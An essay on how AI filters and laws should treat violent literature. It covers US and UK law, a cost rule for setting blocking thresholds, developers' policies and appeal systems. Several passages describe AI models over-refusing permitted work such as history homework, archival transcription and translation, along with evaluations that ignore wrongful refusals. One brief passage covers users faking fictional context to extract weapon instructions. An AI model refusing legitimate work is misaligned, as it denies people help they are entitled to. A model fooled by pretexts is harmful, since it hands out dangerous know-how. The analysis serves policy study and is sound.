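| **Material covered** | Sexual conduct that state law specifically defines | Games in which the player can kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being |
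| **Appeal** | The average person would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (unhealthily sexual) interest | A reasonable person would find that the game as a whole appeals to a "deviant or morbid" interest of minors |
| **Offensiveness** | It depicts the conduct in a patently offensive way | It is patently offensive by community standards of what suits minors |
| **Value** | The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | The game as a whole lacks such value for minors |

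A work is obscene only if it meets every condition in the *Miller* column, so a work with serious literary value is not obscene. California's law also exempted games with serious value, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because a state can't treat violence as a kind of obscenity. In 1948 the Court had already rejected a New York law against publications that massed together "stories of bloodshed and lust".

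Seven of the nine justices voted against the California law, and Antonin Scalia wrote for five of them. Under an earlier decision, a legislature couldn't create a new category of unprotected speech merely because it thought the speech's harm outweighed its value. It had to show a long tradition of restricting such speech.

Scalia cited the Grimms to show that there was no tradition of restricting children's access to violent material. He pointed to the red-hot shoes, the blinded stepsisters and the witch in the oven, and added Homer, Dante and *Lord of the Flies*, all common on school reading lists. His examples leave out that English translators and comics publishers had often removed violence to protect children. But those were private editors, and governments had done much less. When New York's legislature passed a ban on selling some comic books to minors, the governor vetoed it as unconstitutional.

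### How the Court treated the evidence of harm

California could still have saved the law by proving that it was necessary to prevent a serious harm. The state admitted it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that the legislature could make a reasonable prediction from competing studies. Scalia replied that a state that restricts speech because of its content bears the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof isn't enough.

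Justice Scalia was scathing about the studies California relied on to defend its law on violent video games. Most of them showed correlation rather than causation, he wrote, and the effects they did find were small. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". California's main expert, Craig Anderson, had testified that television had about the same effect as games, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and even from a picture of a gun.

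That testimony also weakened California's case because, if cartoons and games had similar effects, restricting only games made little sense as a way of protecting children. The law even let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child a restricted game. It also went too far as a way of helping parents, because it applied to children whose parents didn't mind the games. Scalia thought the industry's own age ratings already gave worried parents most of what they needed.

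Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law should be struck down, but only because it was too vague. Killing and maiming are common in popular entertainment, so the first condition excluded very little. The rest depended on what people consider "deviant" or "morbid". Alito argued that after a long history of obscenity law, people broadly share some norms about sexual material, but that nothing similar exists for violence. The law also treated young children and 17-year-olds alike. Anyone who writes a policy against "gratuitous" violence for an AI filter will have the same difficulty defining the term.

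Alito also thought that Scalia was too quick to compare games with books. A player chooses to kill and may act out the movements, whereas a reader follows a story that someone else has written. Scalia answered that good literature also draws the reader in and that the difference is one of degree. Alito's point gives little reason to restrict a printed Grimm tale, but more reason to restrict a long role-play in which a chatbot acts out a murder with a child.

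The two dissenters would have upheld the law for different reasons. Clarence Thomas argued that the people who adopted the First Amendment expected parents to control what reached their children, so the amendment gave nobody a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Stephen Breyer accepted the Court's strict standard but thought California had met it. He cited long-term studies, experiments and statements from medical and psychological associations, and noted that the law only stopped children from buying certain games without an adult's help.

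Breyer also answered the argument from Grimm by pointing out that literature contains at least as much love as violence, yet the Court lets states restrict sales of sexual material to minors. He found it absurd that a state could stop a 13-year-old boy from buying a magazine with a picture of a naked woman but not a game in which he ties up, tortures and kills a woman. It's a strong objection, and Scalia replied mainly by appealing to history, saying that American law has long treated sex as a special case.

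Breyer admitted he could not say which researchers were right. He would have deferred to the legislature when experts disagreed, whereas Scalia would not allow a restriction until the state had proved its case. The science has since shifted somewhat towards Scalia's position. Breyer had quoted a 2005 resolution of the American Psychological Association on the effects of violent games. In 2020 the association still found a small, reliable link between the games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but said there was not enough evidence to blame them for violent behaviour.

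### Removing books from libraries

*Brown* concerned a ban on private sales. The First Amendment's requirements are much less clear when a public library removes a book from its own shelves.

The Supreme Court has considered the question only once, in *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982). A school board in New York State had removed several books, including Kurt Vonnegut's war novel *Slaughterhouse-Five*. Four justices concluded that a board may not remove books simply because it dislikes their ideas, but may remove them for being educationally unsuitable or "pervasively vulgar". A fifth voted to send the case to trial but didn't join them on the constitutional question, so *Pico* set no binding rule.

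The latest major case, *Little v. Llano County*, arose after county officials in Texas removed 17 books, including a history of the Ku Klux Klan, from the public library. According to the readers' petition, *Little v. Llano Petition for Cert* (Borden, Benavides and DeClark, 2025), the officials acted at the urging of a handful of citizens, and a district court found that they wanted to censor particular viewpoints. The readers won a preliminary order, and in June 2024 a three-judge appeals panel ruled partly in their favour.

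The full Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed this in May 2025. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan, quoted in Texas Scorecard, wrote that the readers were claiming a "brave new right" to receive information from the government in the form of library books. The First Amendment may protect a person's right to receive other private people's speech, but on this view it doesn't oblige a library to stock any particular title. The legal blog post *Book 'Em* (600 Camp, 2025) adds that the ruling treats a library's choice of books as the government's own speech. The dissenters argued that the public has a right to access information and ideas in public libraries.

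The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 December 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County* (2025). The refusal sets no national rule, but it leaves the ruling in force in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, according to Publishers Weekly's *Supreme Court Denies Petition to Hear Little v. Llano County* (2025). This matters because most of the recent school book bans were in Texas. A Texan who thinks a library removed a book because of a bad AI report now has little hope of winning a free speech case over it.

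Other appeals courts may disagree with the Fifth Circuit about library removals, and if they do, the Supreme Court may take one of those cases. School Library Journal's *Supreme Court Will Not Hear Little v. Llano County* reports that Llano County's lawyer, Jonathan Mitchell, urged the Court to wait for those courts to rule.

### Britain's definition of harmful violence

Britain defines by law what violent content can harm children online. The *Online Safety Act 2023* places duties on search services and on services where users share material. Its list of "priority content" includes material that encourages serious violence or gives instructions for it, and also several kinds of depiction:

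- real or realistic serious violence against a person
- the real or realistic serious injury of a person "in graphic detail"
- the same two things for an animal
- realistic serious violence against a fictional creature, or its serious injury in graphic detail

The first item doesn't require graphic detail. "Real" violence includes history, so a photograph of a massacre qualifies, and "realistic" violence includes much serious fiction. The item on fictional creatures almost perfectly fits one of Scalia's examples, the scene in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus grinds a burning stake into the Cyclops's eye. Homer describes the eyeball hissing and its roots crackling. A Grimm tale is perhaps less likely to qualify, since it usually reports such things in a sentence and is hardly realistic.

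*Miller* protects works of serious value, but these clauses make no exception for literature, art or education. The Act also exempts pornography that consists only of text, while its clauses on violence have no such exemption. Read literally, the Act exempts an explicit sex scene on a fan fiction site but covers a graphic battle scene on the same site.

The regulator, Ofcom, can soften this through its interpretation. Its *Guidance on content harmful to children* gives examples of what the regulator does and does not consider harmful. In a presentation on the children's rules, Lazarus (2026) notes that journalism, content of democratic importance and violence in games need additional context. The risk factors on the same slide, such as recommendation systems and links, concern how material spreads. A recommendation system repeatedly showing execution videos to a 12-year-old is a different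 problem from a pupil looking up the French Revolution.

Under the Act, a service doesn't have to prove that a violent depiction would hurt anyone, because Parliament has already included such depictions in the named categories. Material outside those categories counts only if it presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act*, a law firm's summary. If that standard applied to violent depictions, a service would at least have to consider whether reading Homer harms anyone.

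Adults should lose little under this scheme. The largest services must give adults ways to avoid certain content, but that requirement doesn't cover depictions of violence. In practice, services can't treat adults and children differently unless they can tell them apart, and many introduced age checks when the duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. About a week later, BBC Verify reported that X had restricted a post showing Goya's painting *Saturn Devouring His Son*, along with posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The painting shows a god eating his child, so the clauses on violence are a likely reason for the restriction, but Saturn's nudity could be another.

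This is milder than Michigan's old law, because adults who pass the age check can still see the painting. But adults who don't want to show a social media company their face or an identity document get the version meant for children.

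## Where should the threshold lie?

No single threshold suits every text, because the right one depends on how much harm would come from wrongly blocking the text compared with wrongly allowing it. A filter that stops an archivist from transcribing a lynching report does real harm and protects almost nobody. Keeping a frightening tale out of a small child's story app does little harm, since there are plenty of other tales.

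### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a text will do harm if the filter allows it. Let *H* be the cost of wrongly allowing a harmful text and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of allowing the text is then *pH*, and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is the better choice when:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

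Moving all the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*, so the filter should block only when:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If *H* is ten times *B*, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the filter should block a text even if it is only 10% likely to do some harm. If *H* is a quarter of *B*, the threshold is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the filter should allow a text even if it is 75% likely to do some harm.

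To set the threshold, developers only have to decide how many wrongly blocked novels would be as bad as one missed threat, because only the ratio between the two harms matters. Developers who use a threshold of 0.5, as GLiGuard's did, are in effect treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

The rule also shows when a filter does more harm than good. In the earlier example of a million requests, the filter flagged 10,940, of which 950 (8.7%) were harmful. That is just below the 9% threshold that applies when *H* is ten times *B*. Blocking everything the filter flagged would prevent 9,500*B* of harm but lose 9,990*B* by blocking harmless requests, so it would be slightly better to block nothing.

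A developer can't use a classifier's score as *p*, because the score doesn't measure the risk of harm. To estimate *p*, the developer would need people to judge a sample of texts with similar scores from the same kind of product, and count how many were harmful.

### Warning as a third choice

A filter can also let a text through with a warning. Suppose that *p* is 0.1, *H* is 10 and *B* is 5, and that a warning carries a penalty of 0.2 and halves the harm.

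| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | 0.1 × 10 | 1.0 |
| **Block** | 0.9 × 5 | 4.5 |
| **Warn** | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 | 0.7 |

With these losses, a warning is best when the probability *p* is between 0.04 and 0.48. Without warnings, the filter should block whenever *p* is above 0.33, so a filter that can warn people should block less.

The result depends on how well the warning works and how much harm it does. The 0.2 has to account for readers who see "mature content" and put a good book down, which is what librarians worry about. If that figure were 0.6, the total for warning would be 1.1, and allowing the text without comment would be better. A warning also does nothing to stop someone who wants instructions for an attack. In an example from OpenAI, a model gives a disclaimer before writing a recruiting pamphlet for the Islamic State group, and the answer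 is still unacceptable.

Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* describes a similar three-way policy. The company removes the most graphic material, puts warning labels on other material and restricts what younger users can see.

Human review is worthwhile for some texts. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its classifier, suggests that developers can use the scores to send texts to human reviewers. In the example above, the best automatic choice costs 0.7 per text, so it would be worth paying up to that amount for a reviewer who was always right.

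### What the words do

A text's effects should count for more than how bloody it is. Four texts could all concern a man who cuts his mother's throat: a newspaper report, a song that celebrates him, a note that threatens a neighbour with the same fate, and a guide to getting away with it. The report may upset people. The song might persuade somebody that the killing was admirable. The note puts a particular person in fear or danger, and the guide gives its readers an ability they didn't have. *H* therefore rises from the report to the guide, even though the guide may contain no blood.

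Removing depictions of violence usually harms a work more than removing usable instructions does. A war memoir loses its subject if the killing is cut, but a thriller loses almost nothing if the bomb-maker's quantities are vague. The threshold for blocking should therefore be high for depictions and extremely low for usable instructions.

Praise is the hardest of these to judge. The experiment with Bible passages gives some reason to worry about praise of violence, but many literary characters praise killing, and often the author disagrees with them. Praise should raise *H* substantially only if the work itself urges readers to hurt real, living people. The software company Adobe makes some of these distinctions in its content policy, which defines promotion, glorification and incitement separately.

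Classifiers don't always distinguish between mentioning violence and promoting it. OpenAI warns in its documentation that its moderation tool may flag a model's refusal to help with a weapon, presumably because the refusal mentions the weapon.

### Published texts and supplied texts

Blocking a tale that is freely available online prevents less harm, but it also withholds less benefit. If availability halves both *H* and *B*, the threshold doesn't move, so availability alone doesn't justify allowing every published text.

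Publication is a reason for leniency only if it lowers *H* more than *B*. It probably does for dangerous information, because after a refusal someone determined to do harm will keep looking, while a teacher preparing a lesson may give up. It doesn't for stories that frighten children, because a child is just as upset by a story that is also in the library.

The argument is much stronger when the user supplies the text, because a block then withholds only the transcription or translation, which may take the most effort. *H* is close to zero, while *B* is unchanged. OpenAI adds that many simpler tools can translate or reformat a text.

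This reasoning is weaker when a person has a text but can't read it. Translating attack instructions could give them something they couldn't use before, though translating a poem about a massacre does no harm.

When a user asks for new fiction, no copy exists elsewhere to lessen the harm of either refusing or complying. The decision should then depend almost entirely on the effects the new text would have.

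A larger readership doesn't by itself change the threshold for screening a library, because it multiplies the harm of allowing a book and the harm of blocking it equally. But readers differ. If a book would badly upset one pupil in 50, removing it for everyone makes sense only when upsetting that pupil is more than 49 times as bad as denying the book to one of the others. A librarian who knows the pupils can usually avoid this choice.

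### The reader's age and the rest of the book

A reader's age should affect the threshold for harm to the reader, such as nightmares, but it matters much less for harm to other people, because a guide to an attack is dangerous in an adult's hands too. For a small child, *H* is higher because a story can cause weeks of fear, and *B* is often lower because another story will do. Neither is true of a teenager who has to write an essay about a particular play.

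The rest of the work matters in a different way. It rarely changes how bad a mistake would be, but it can change *p* a great deal. Take the shout from the murder report, "Damn her, I'll kill her". Suppose that 30% of fragments like this are real threats, that 95% of the harmless ones come with a narrator in the surrounding text, and that only 2% of the real threats do. Once the filter has found a narrator, the probability of a real threat is:

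(0.3 × 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.9%

If *H* is ten times *B*, the threshold is 9%. The filter should block the fragment when it appears alone, because 30% is above that threshold, and allow it when the surrounding page is available.

Literary context doesn't make instructions less dangerous. A working recipe for a weapon is just as usable when someone copies it out of a 600-page novel with an anti-war message. Judging a passage by the whole work is therefore a good rule for depictions and praise of violence, but a bad one for technical detail.

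### What developers' rules allow

AI developers write their rules in different ways. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of whether models follow such rules, describes OpenAI's *Model Spec* as comprehensive, with detailed guidelines. Anthropic says it trained its Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and it trains its models against a "constitution" of principles. Helpfulness and harmlessness correspond roughly to avoiding *B* and avoiding *H*. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how to weigh one against the other. The words "helpful" and "harmless" don't specify this, so a model trained on broad principles has to do more of the weighing itself.

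The latest *Model Spec* came out on 29 October 2026. It groups its guidance around five values, including harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under this value, models should respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what the user wants. This could help a novelist who has discussed the same book with ChatGPT for months.

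The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec probably treats violent literature much as the previous one did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two editions similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules on gore or supplied text in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

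In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI sorts disallowed material into three groups, and context matters more in some than in others.

| Group | Main example | Exceptions for context | If the user supplies the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Sexual content involving minors | None for producing it, though factual, non-graphic discussion is allowed | Still prohibited |
| **Restricted** | Detailed steps for hurting people | None, even for historical questions | The model may transform it, within limits |
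| **Sensitive** | Extreme gore | Science, history, news, art and other suitable contexts | The model may transform it |

This mostly matches the cost rule. *H* is so large for attack instructions that hardly any excuse could bring *p* below the threshold, while for gore it is small enough that a good reason should be enough to allow the content.

The exception for supplied text has limits. It covers only "limited requests", and OpenAI does not define how many pages that means. OpenAI may also add precautions outside the model, such as blocking specific requests, and the model is not allowed to clarify or correct instructions for doing harm. But read literally, the exception lets a model translate dangerous instructions, and the argument that the user already has the text is weakest for translation.

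OpenAI doesn't let developers turn off its gore rule, so a company that builds a horror-writing app has to rely on the rule's exception for art. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to let developers and users generate gore in "age-appropriate contexts".

YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* ban gore "intended to shock or disgust viewers" and encouragement of violence, but YouTube may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context. The focus on purpose is sensible, but the word "may" leaves the decision to YouTube, so a history teacher can't know in advance whether a clip will be removed.

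### Rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what to expect. Models should take extra care with graphic content, among other subjects.

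Models should also refuse violent role-play with teenagers. The trade magazine CDO Magazine reports that this includes first-person violent role-play that isn't graphic, and that the teen limits apply even if the user calls the request "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational". There is a reasonable case for being stricter about role-play than about reading, and Justice Alito made a similar point about video games. But schoolwork really is educational, and a model that applied the limits to every mention of violence would refuse to help with a lot of history homework.

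OpenAI seems to want to avoid overblocking. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced a separate version of the chatbot in August, describes safeguards that reduce exposure to harmful content "while preserving the ability to learn, create, and explore". OpenAI has also published policies that other developers can give to its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers, including policies on graphic violence and on romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) warns that vague rules can lead to both gaps in protection and "overly broad filtering".

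It is hard to check whether the balance is right, because OpenAI's main published measure does not count wrongful refusals. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports how often the models avoided producing disallowed material in difficult conversations, so a model that refused to describe any battle would get a perfect score for gore. The document also introduces tests of graphic violence for users under 18, but it gives no rate of wrongful refusals for them.

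A test for disallowed content can count correct behaviour as a failure. GPT-5.5 got a low score for hateful content in OpenAI's testing, 0.868 out of 1. OpenAI investigated and found that the cause was requests to translate text containing disallowed material. Its policies permit such translation. If OpenAI had trained the model to raise the score without investigating, it might have taught the model to refuse these requests from historians.

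### Five cases

The table applies the cost rule to five cases, two of which need different answers for different requests. The numbers are rough judgements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Request | *H* | *B* | Block if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slaughtering tale, child of eight alone** | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| **Slaughtering tale, parent asks for it** | 4 | 3 | 0.43 |
| ***Titus Andronicus*, pupil of 13** | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
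| **Lynching report to transcribe** | 1 | 20 | 0.95 |
| **Killer's manifesto, full text on request** | 50 | 1 | 0.02 |
| **Killer's manifesto, analysis of a supplied copy** | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| **New war novel** | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |

In the Grimm tale "How Some Children Played at Slaughtering", one child kills another in a game of butchers. Suppose a quarter of eight-year-olds would be badly upset by it. If a child is using a story app alone, a warning probably won't help, because a curious child will read on. The expected loss is then 1.0 for allowing the tale, 1.2 for adding a warning that the child ignores, and 0.75 for blocking it, so the app should pick another tale.

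If a parent asks for the tale by name, *B* is higher because the parent has a reason for wanting this one. The loss is now 2.25 for blocking and 1.0 for allowing. A warning lets the parent read the tale first or keep it for later, and if it halves the harm, the loss falls to 0.7. A chatbot should therefore warn the parent and give the full text. It shouldn't invent a version in which the boy survives and present it as the Grimms'.

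The answer for the child depends on the numbers. If only one child in ten would be badly upset, the expected harm would be 0.4 from allowing the tale and 0.9 from blocking it. OpenAI's principles for teenagers don't settle the question either, since they apply only from age 13.

In *Titus Andronicus*, Shakespeare's bloodiest play, two brothers rape Titus's daughter Lavinia, cut out her tongue and cut off her hands. Titus later kills them and serves them to their mother in a pie. A 13-year-old who has to study the play needs to know all this, and a chatbot should explain it plainly, without adding gore. A teacher has probably given the pupil the play, so refusing to explain it would withhold help without shielding the pupil from the violence.

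The entertainment industry's usual standards would put the threshold elsewhere. AI Dungeon, a product that generates interactive stories, allows death and injury in its tier for readers of 13 and over, but "without gore or excessive detail". *Titus* would fail that test. The restriction is reasonable for stories a machine invents to entertain teenagers, but it is a poor guide to what pupils may study.

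The ban on violent role-play is harder to apply here. The chatbot should decline if the pupil asks it to improvise as one of the brothers while the pupil plays Lavinia. Taking turns reading Shakespeare's lines aloud is also acting, but it follows a fixed text that a class might read together. The chatbot should probably allow that for most scenes, though a teacher would be a better partner for the worst ones.

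An archivist supplies a scan of an old newspaper report of a lynching and asks for a transcription. The report may contain slurs, describe torture and approve of the mob. All of this is evidence about the killing and the newspaper, so the transcription should reproduce it exactly. Refusing, or replacing a slur with a politer word, would corrupt the record of a crime against a real person, which is why *B* is 20 in the table.

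A warning isn't justified for an archivist transcribing lynching reports either, because the archivist knows what they contain. If a warning has a downside of 0.2 and halves a harm of 1, it is worthwhile only when the probability of harm, *p*, is above 0.4. If the archive later puts the page online, it can add a note outside the transcription for the public.

OpenAI's exception for supplied text fits this case well. Even its ban on filling in missing parts of disallowed material is useful, because an archivist would rather see "illegible" than a plausible guess at a victim's name. But 50,000 pages may not count as a "limited" request.

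Many killers publish manifestos to win admirers and imitators, so each new copy may serve the writer's purpose. Online availability is therefore a weaker reason to reproduce a manifesto than to reproduce a novel. Most people who ask about a manifesto can learn what they need from a summary with a few short quotations, which makes *B* small. If someone simply asks for the full text, a chatbot should offer that summary instead.

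The threshold for the same document rises from 0.02 to 0.83 when a researcher supplies a copy and asks which conspiracy theories it draws on, because the answer would be criticism, the researcher already has the text, and a refusal could delay work that might prevent another attack. OpenAI's rules lead to much the same result. They allow factual and critical discussion of violent extremism but forbid a model from praising it, helping with it, or using a title to retrieve disallowed text.

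Translation falls between these two requests. A court, a newspaper or an admirer abroad may need it. A model could reasonably translate the argument for someone who has supplied the text, mark the source clearly, and replace any usable attack instructions with a note that they were omitted. This is stricter than a literal reading of OpenAI's exception, but an investigator who saw the note would know to ask a human translator for the rest.

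An unknown writer asks a model for help with a massacre scene in a war novel. Because the scene is a depiction, failing to block it would rarely hurt anyone, while refusing would delay a book that nobody else is writing. The model should write the scene, and it may need to be horrible, because a tidy massacre would be somewhat dishonest. The answer should change if the scene were used for something else, such as giving working instructions for a bomb or calling for the killing of members of a real group today.

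If "artistic" in OpenAI's exception means art of proven quality, an unpublished writer can't qualify, since no critic has read the book. The word should refer to the kind of work the writer is making, because a bad war novel is no more harmful than a good one.

### Famous books and unknown ones

One objection to these factors is that they favour the established canon. A model's training data includes centuries of criticism explaining the purpose of the violence in *Titus Andronicus*, but it may include nothing about a first novel from Lagos or a Hindi story that Indian teachers would recognise. The filter blocked "Raksha Bandhan" even though it was also a classic.

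An exemption for classics would make this worse. Publishers and universities chose the canon, and they overlooked many writers for bad reasons. Adobe's exception for fine art, which gives sculptures as an example, shows how such a rule can favour work already in museums. It would probably not have protected the manga on the Salford school's list.

The threshold rule doesn't need an exemption for famous works, because the threshold for depictions is high whoever wrote them. Fame should matter only as evidence about the parts of a work that the filter can't see, and an unknown writer can supply that evidence by submitting more of the manuscript. Developers could test for bias by comparing how often the model refuses equally violent passages from famous and obscure books, in several languages, with and without titles and authors' names. If including Shakespeare's name lowers the refusal rate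 much more than including an obscure author's name, reputation is affecting the model's decisions.

Famous books will keep some advantage, because a model can judge a passage from a play better when it has learnt the whole play. That is a reason to be more careful before blocking unfamiliar work, particularly in languages where the classifier is less reliable.

### When the user lies about the context

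Another objection is that false context can mislead a system that takes context into account. People have disguised requests for harmful instructions as fiction or history.

The best defence against false claims is to consider what a liar would gain. Someone who pretends to be a novelist to get a battle scene gains only the scene, but the same lie could get them working instructions for a weapon, which could kill people. A developer can therefore believe almost everyone who asks for a depiction of violence, but almost nobody who asks for instructions.

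Suppose one in 20 people who claim to be novelists is lying and means harm, so *p* is 0.05. If *H* and *B* are equal for a violent scene, the threshold is 0.5 and the model should write it. If *H* is 1,000 times *B*, as it might be for weapon instructions, the threshold is about 0.001 and the model should refuse, even though 19 in 20 of the people asking are honest. The honest novelists lose little, because their readers don't need working instructions.

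Asking users about their motives doesn't help much, because honest users would find the question insulting and dishonest ones would lie again. OpenAI tells its models never to ask users to clarify their intent as a way of deciding whether to refuse.

Context that is hard to fake should count for more than a sentence at the start of a prompt. A scan of a dated newspaper page is better evidence than a claim to be a historian, and an account that a university archive has set up for its staff is better still. Explaining themselves may not help honest people either. In the Swiss court tests, a small Llama model refused far more often when told that the user was a lawyer.

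### When nobody knows the reader's age

A different threshold for children is useful only if the system can tell who is a child. OpenAI estimates users' ages automatically. When it isn't confident in an estimate, it gives the user the teen version and lets adults verify their age. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain*, the company acknowledges that its automated systems can make mistakes.

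The rule for weighing errors also applies when a user's age is uncertain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 such users are under 18, and showing a graphic scene to a minor is five times as bad as withholding it from an adult. If each adult who loses the scene counts as one unit of harm, treating everyone as a teenager causes 900 units and treating everyone as an adult causes 500, so the adult default is better. Immersive violent role-play might be 20 times as bad for a minor. Treating everyone as an adult would then cause 2,000 units, so the teen rules are the better default. With one minor in ten, the two defaults cause equal harm when the harm to a minor is nine times the loss to an adult.

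A single age setting for the whole account is therefore too crude. When age is uncertain, a chatbot could refuse violent role-play but still explain *Titus* and transcribe the lynching report, since it should do both for a 13-year-old. As of November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbade exposing minors to "age-inappropriate" graphic violence, which leaves room for graphic material that suits their age. Mistaking an adult for a teenager matters less when the teen version handles more of literature and history properly.

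## What would a fair appeal look like?

A fair appeal would tell users what triggered the filter, let them add missing context, and give them a decision while they still need the text. AI companies currently offer much narrower appeals, which usually cover the loss of an account but hardly ever cover a blocked answer.

### What users can do now

Gao and colleagues read the moderation policies of 14 AI tools in late 2024. Only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, mostly for restricted accounts rather than blocked requests or deleted answers. Only three invited feedback on a questionable block. DreamStudio, an image generator, told users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

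The largest companies' help pages still describe much the same arrangement. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* tells users they can appeal a warning through a link in the email or an online form. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* gives banned users a form and warned users an email address, and adds that replies are slower than normal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes an appeal only for restricted accounts. None of these pages explains how to contest a single refused answer.

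Account appeals can also go badly. Gao and colleagues cite a Reddit user who said it took five months to recover an OpenAI account. *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a rejection that arrived within seconds. *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”* reports a wait of more than 14 days for an answer due in two. These are anecdotes, and some people who complain about a ban deserved it. But a reply to rvarella in *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, confirms that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts.

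### Reasons, complaints and outside review in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to most online services since February 2024. It gives people whose posts or accounts a platform restricts a route with three stages:

1. **Reasons.** A service that stores users' material must give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts that material for being illegal or against its terms, in the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Under *Article 17*, the statement has to identify the rule, explain why the material breaks it, and set out how to seek redress.
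2. **Internal complaint.** An online platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff have to supervise the decisions, and software can't make them alone.
3. **Out-of-court settlement.** A user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. It normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays the fees if it loses, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

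The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems by February 2026, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The internal stage therefore handles nearly all appeals, and without it the outside bodies would be overloaded.

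An appeal also depends on how well the platform explains its decision. The German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argued in a complaint about YouTube that users can do little to contest a mistake without enough information. If a platform tells a war archive only that a video "violates our policies", the archive has no specific objection to answer.

The Act may have caused some of the errors that users later got reversed. Szczepanski (2026), in *DSA : Strengthening Platform Moderation*, interprets the Commission's data as showing that automated moderation became stricter once the law applied. In the first half of 2025, 99% of the platforms' decisions were based on their own terms rather than on a report of illegal content. Similarly, when a chatbot refuses to write a battle scene, the reason is nearly always a company's rule rather than the law.

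### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board hears very few cases and explains its decisions at length. A user must first appeal to Meta and can then submit the case to the Board, which picks cases that raise wider questions. A panel considers the whole post, questions Meta, and takes comments from experts and the public before the Board publishes its decision. Meta must follow the ruling on that post. It must also respond to the Board's recommendations about Meta's rules, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

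The Board can't be the ordinary remedy for somebody whose post has been removed. By the end of 2021, about 14 months after it opened, users had submitted more than a million appeals and the Board had decided 20 cases, roughly one for every 50,000 appeals. It overturned Meta in 14 of them.

But the Board also affects cases it never decides. Meta reviewed the 130 cases the Board shortlisted in that period and concluded that it had been wrong in 51. Those posts were not a random sample, but the figure suggests that a careful second look by the same company can correct many mistakes. The published decisions also give reviewers worked examples. In its rulings on the wampum belt and the Russian poem, the Board explained how to treat a quotation that condemns violence.

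### Unblocking websites in libraries

For over 20 years, American libraries have used a simpler remedy, which is to let readers ask a librarian to unblock a page. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires libraries that take certain federal money to filter out obscene images and child sexual abuse material, and also images harmful to minors when a minor is using the computer. Filters also block many harmless pages, and a group of libraries and readers challenged the law.

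In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the Children's Internet Protection Act by six votes to three. No opinion won a majority, but the decision depended largely on how easily a reader could get past a wrongful block. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, thought that any constitutional problem with wrongful blocking disappeared because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn off the filter. Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result on the understanding that librarians would do this "without significant delay". If a library couldn't or wouldn't, he wrote, its readers could still sue.

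The dissenters doubted that letting readers ask librarians to unblock a page was enough. John Paul Stevens pointed out that readers can't tell whether a blocked page is worth asking for if they can't see it. David Souter noted that the law allowed librarians to unblock material but didn't require them to. Readers may also be embarrassed to ask, though Rehnquist replied that the Constitution doesn't guarantee anyone a library visit without embarrassment.

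Libraries have not always done what Kennedy assumed they would. The North Central Regional Library District in Washington State reviewed individual sites on request but refused to turn off its filter for adults, and the state's supreme court upheld that policy in 2010.

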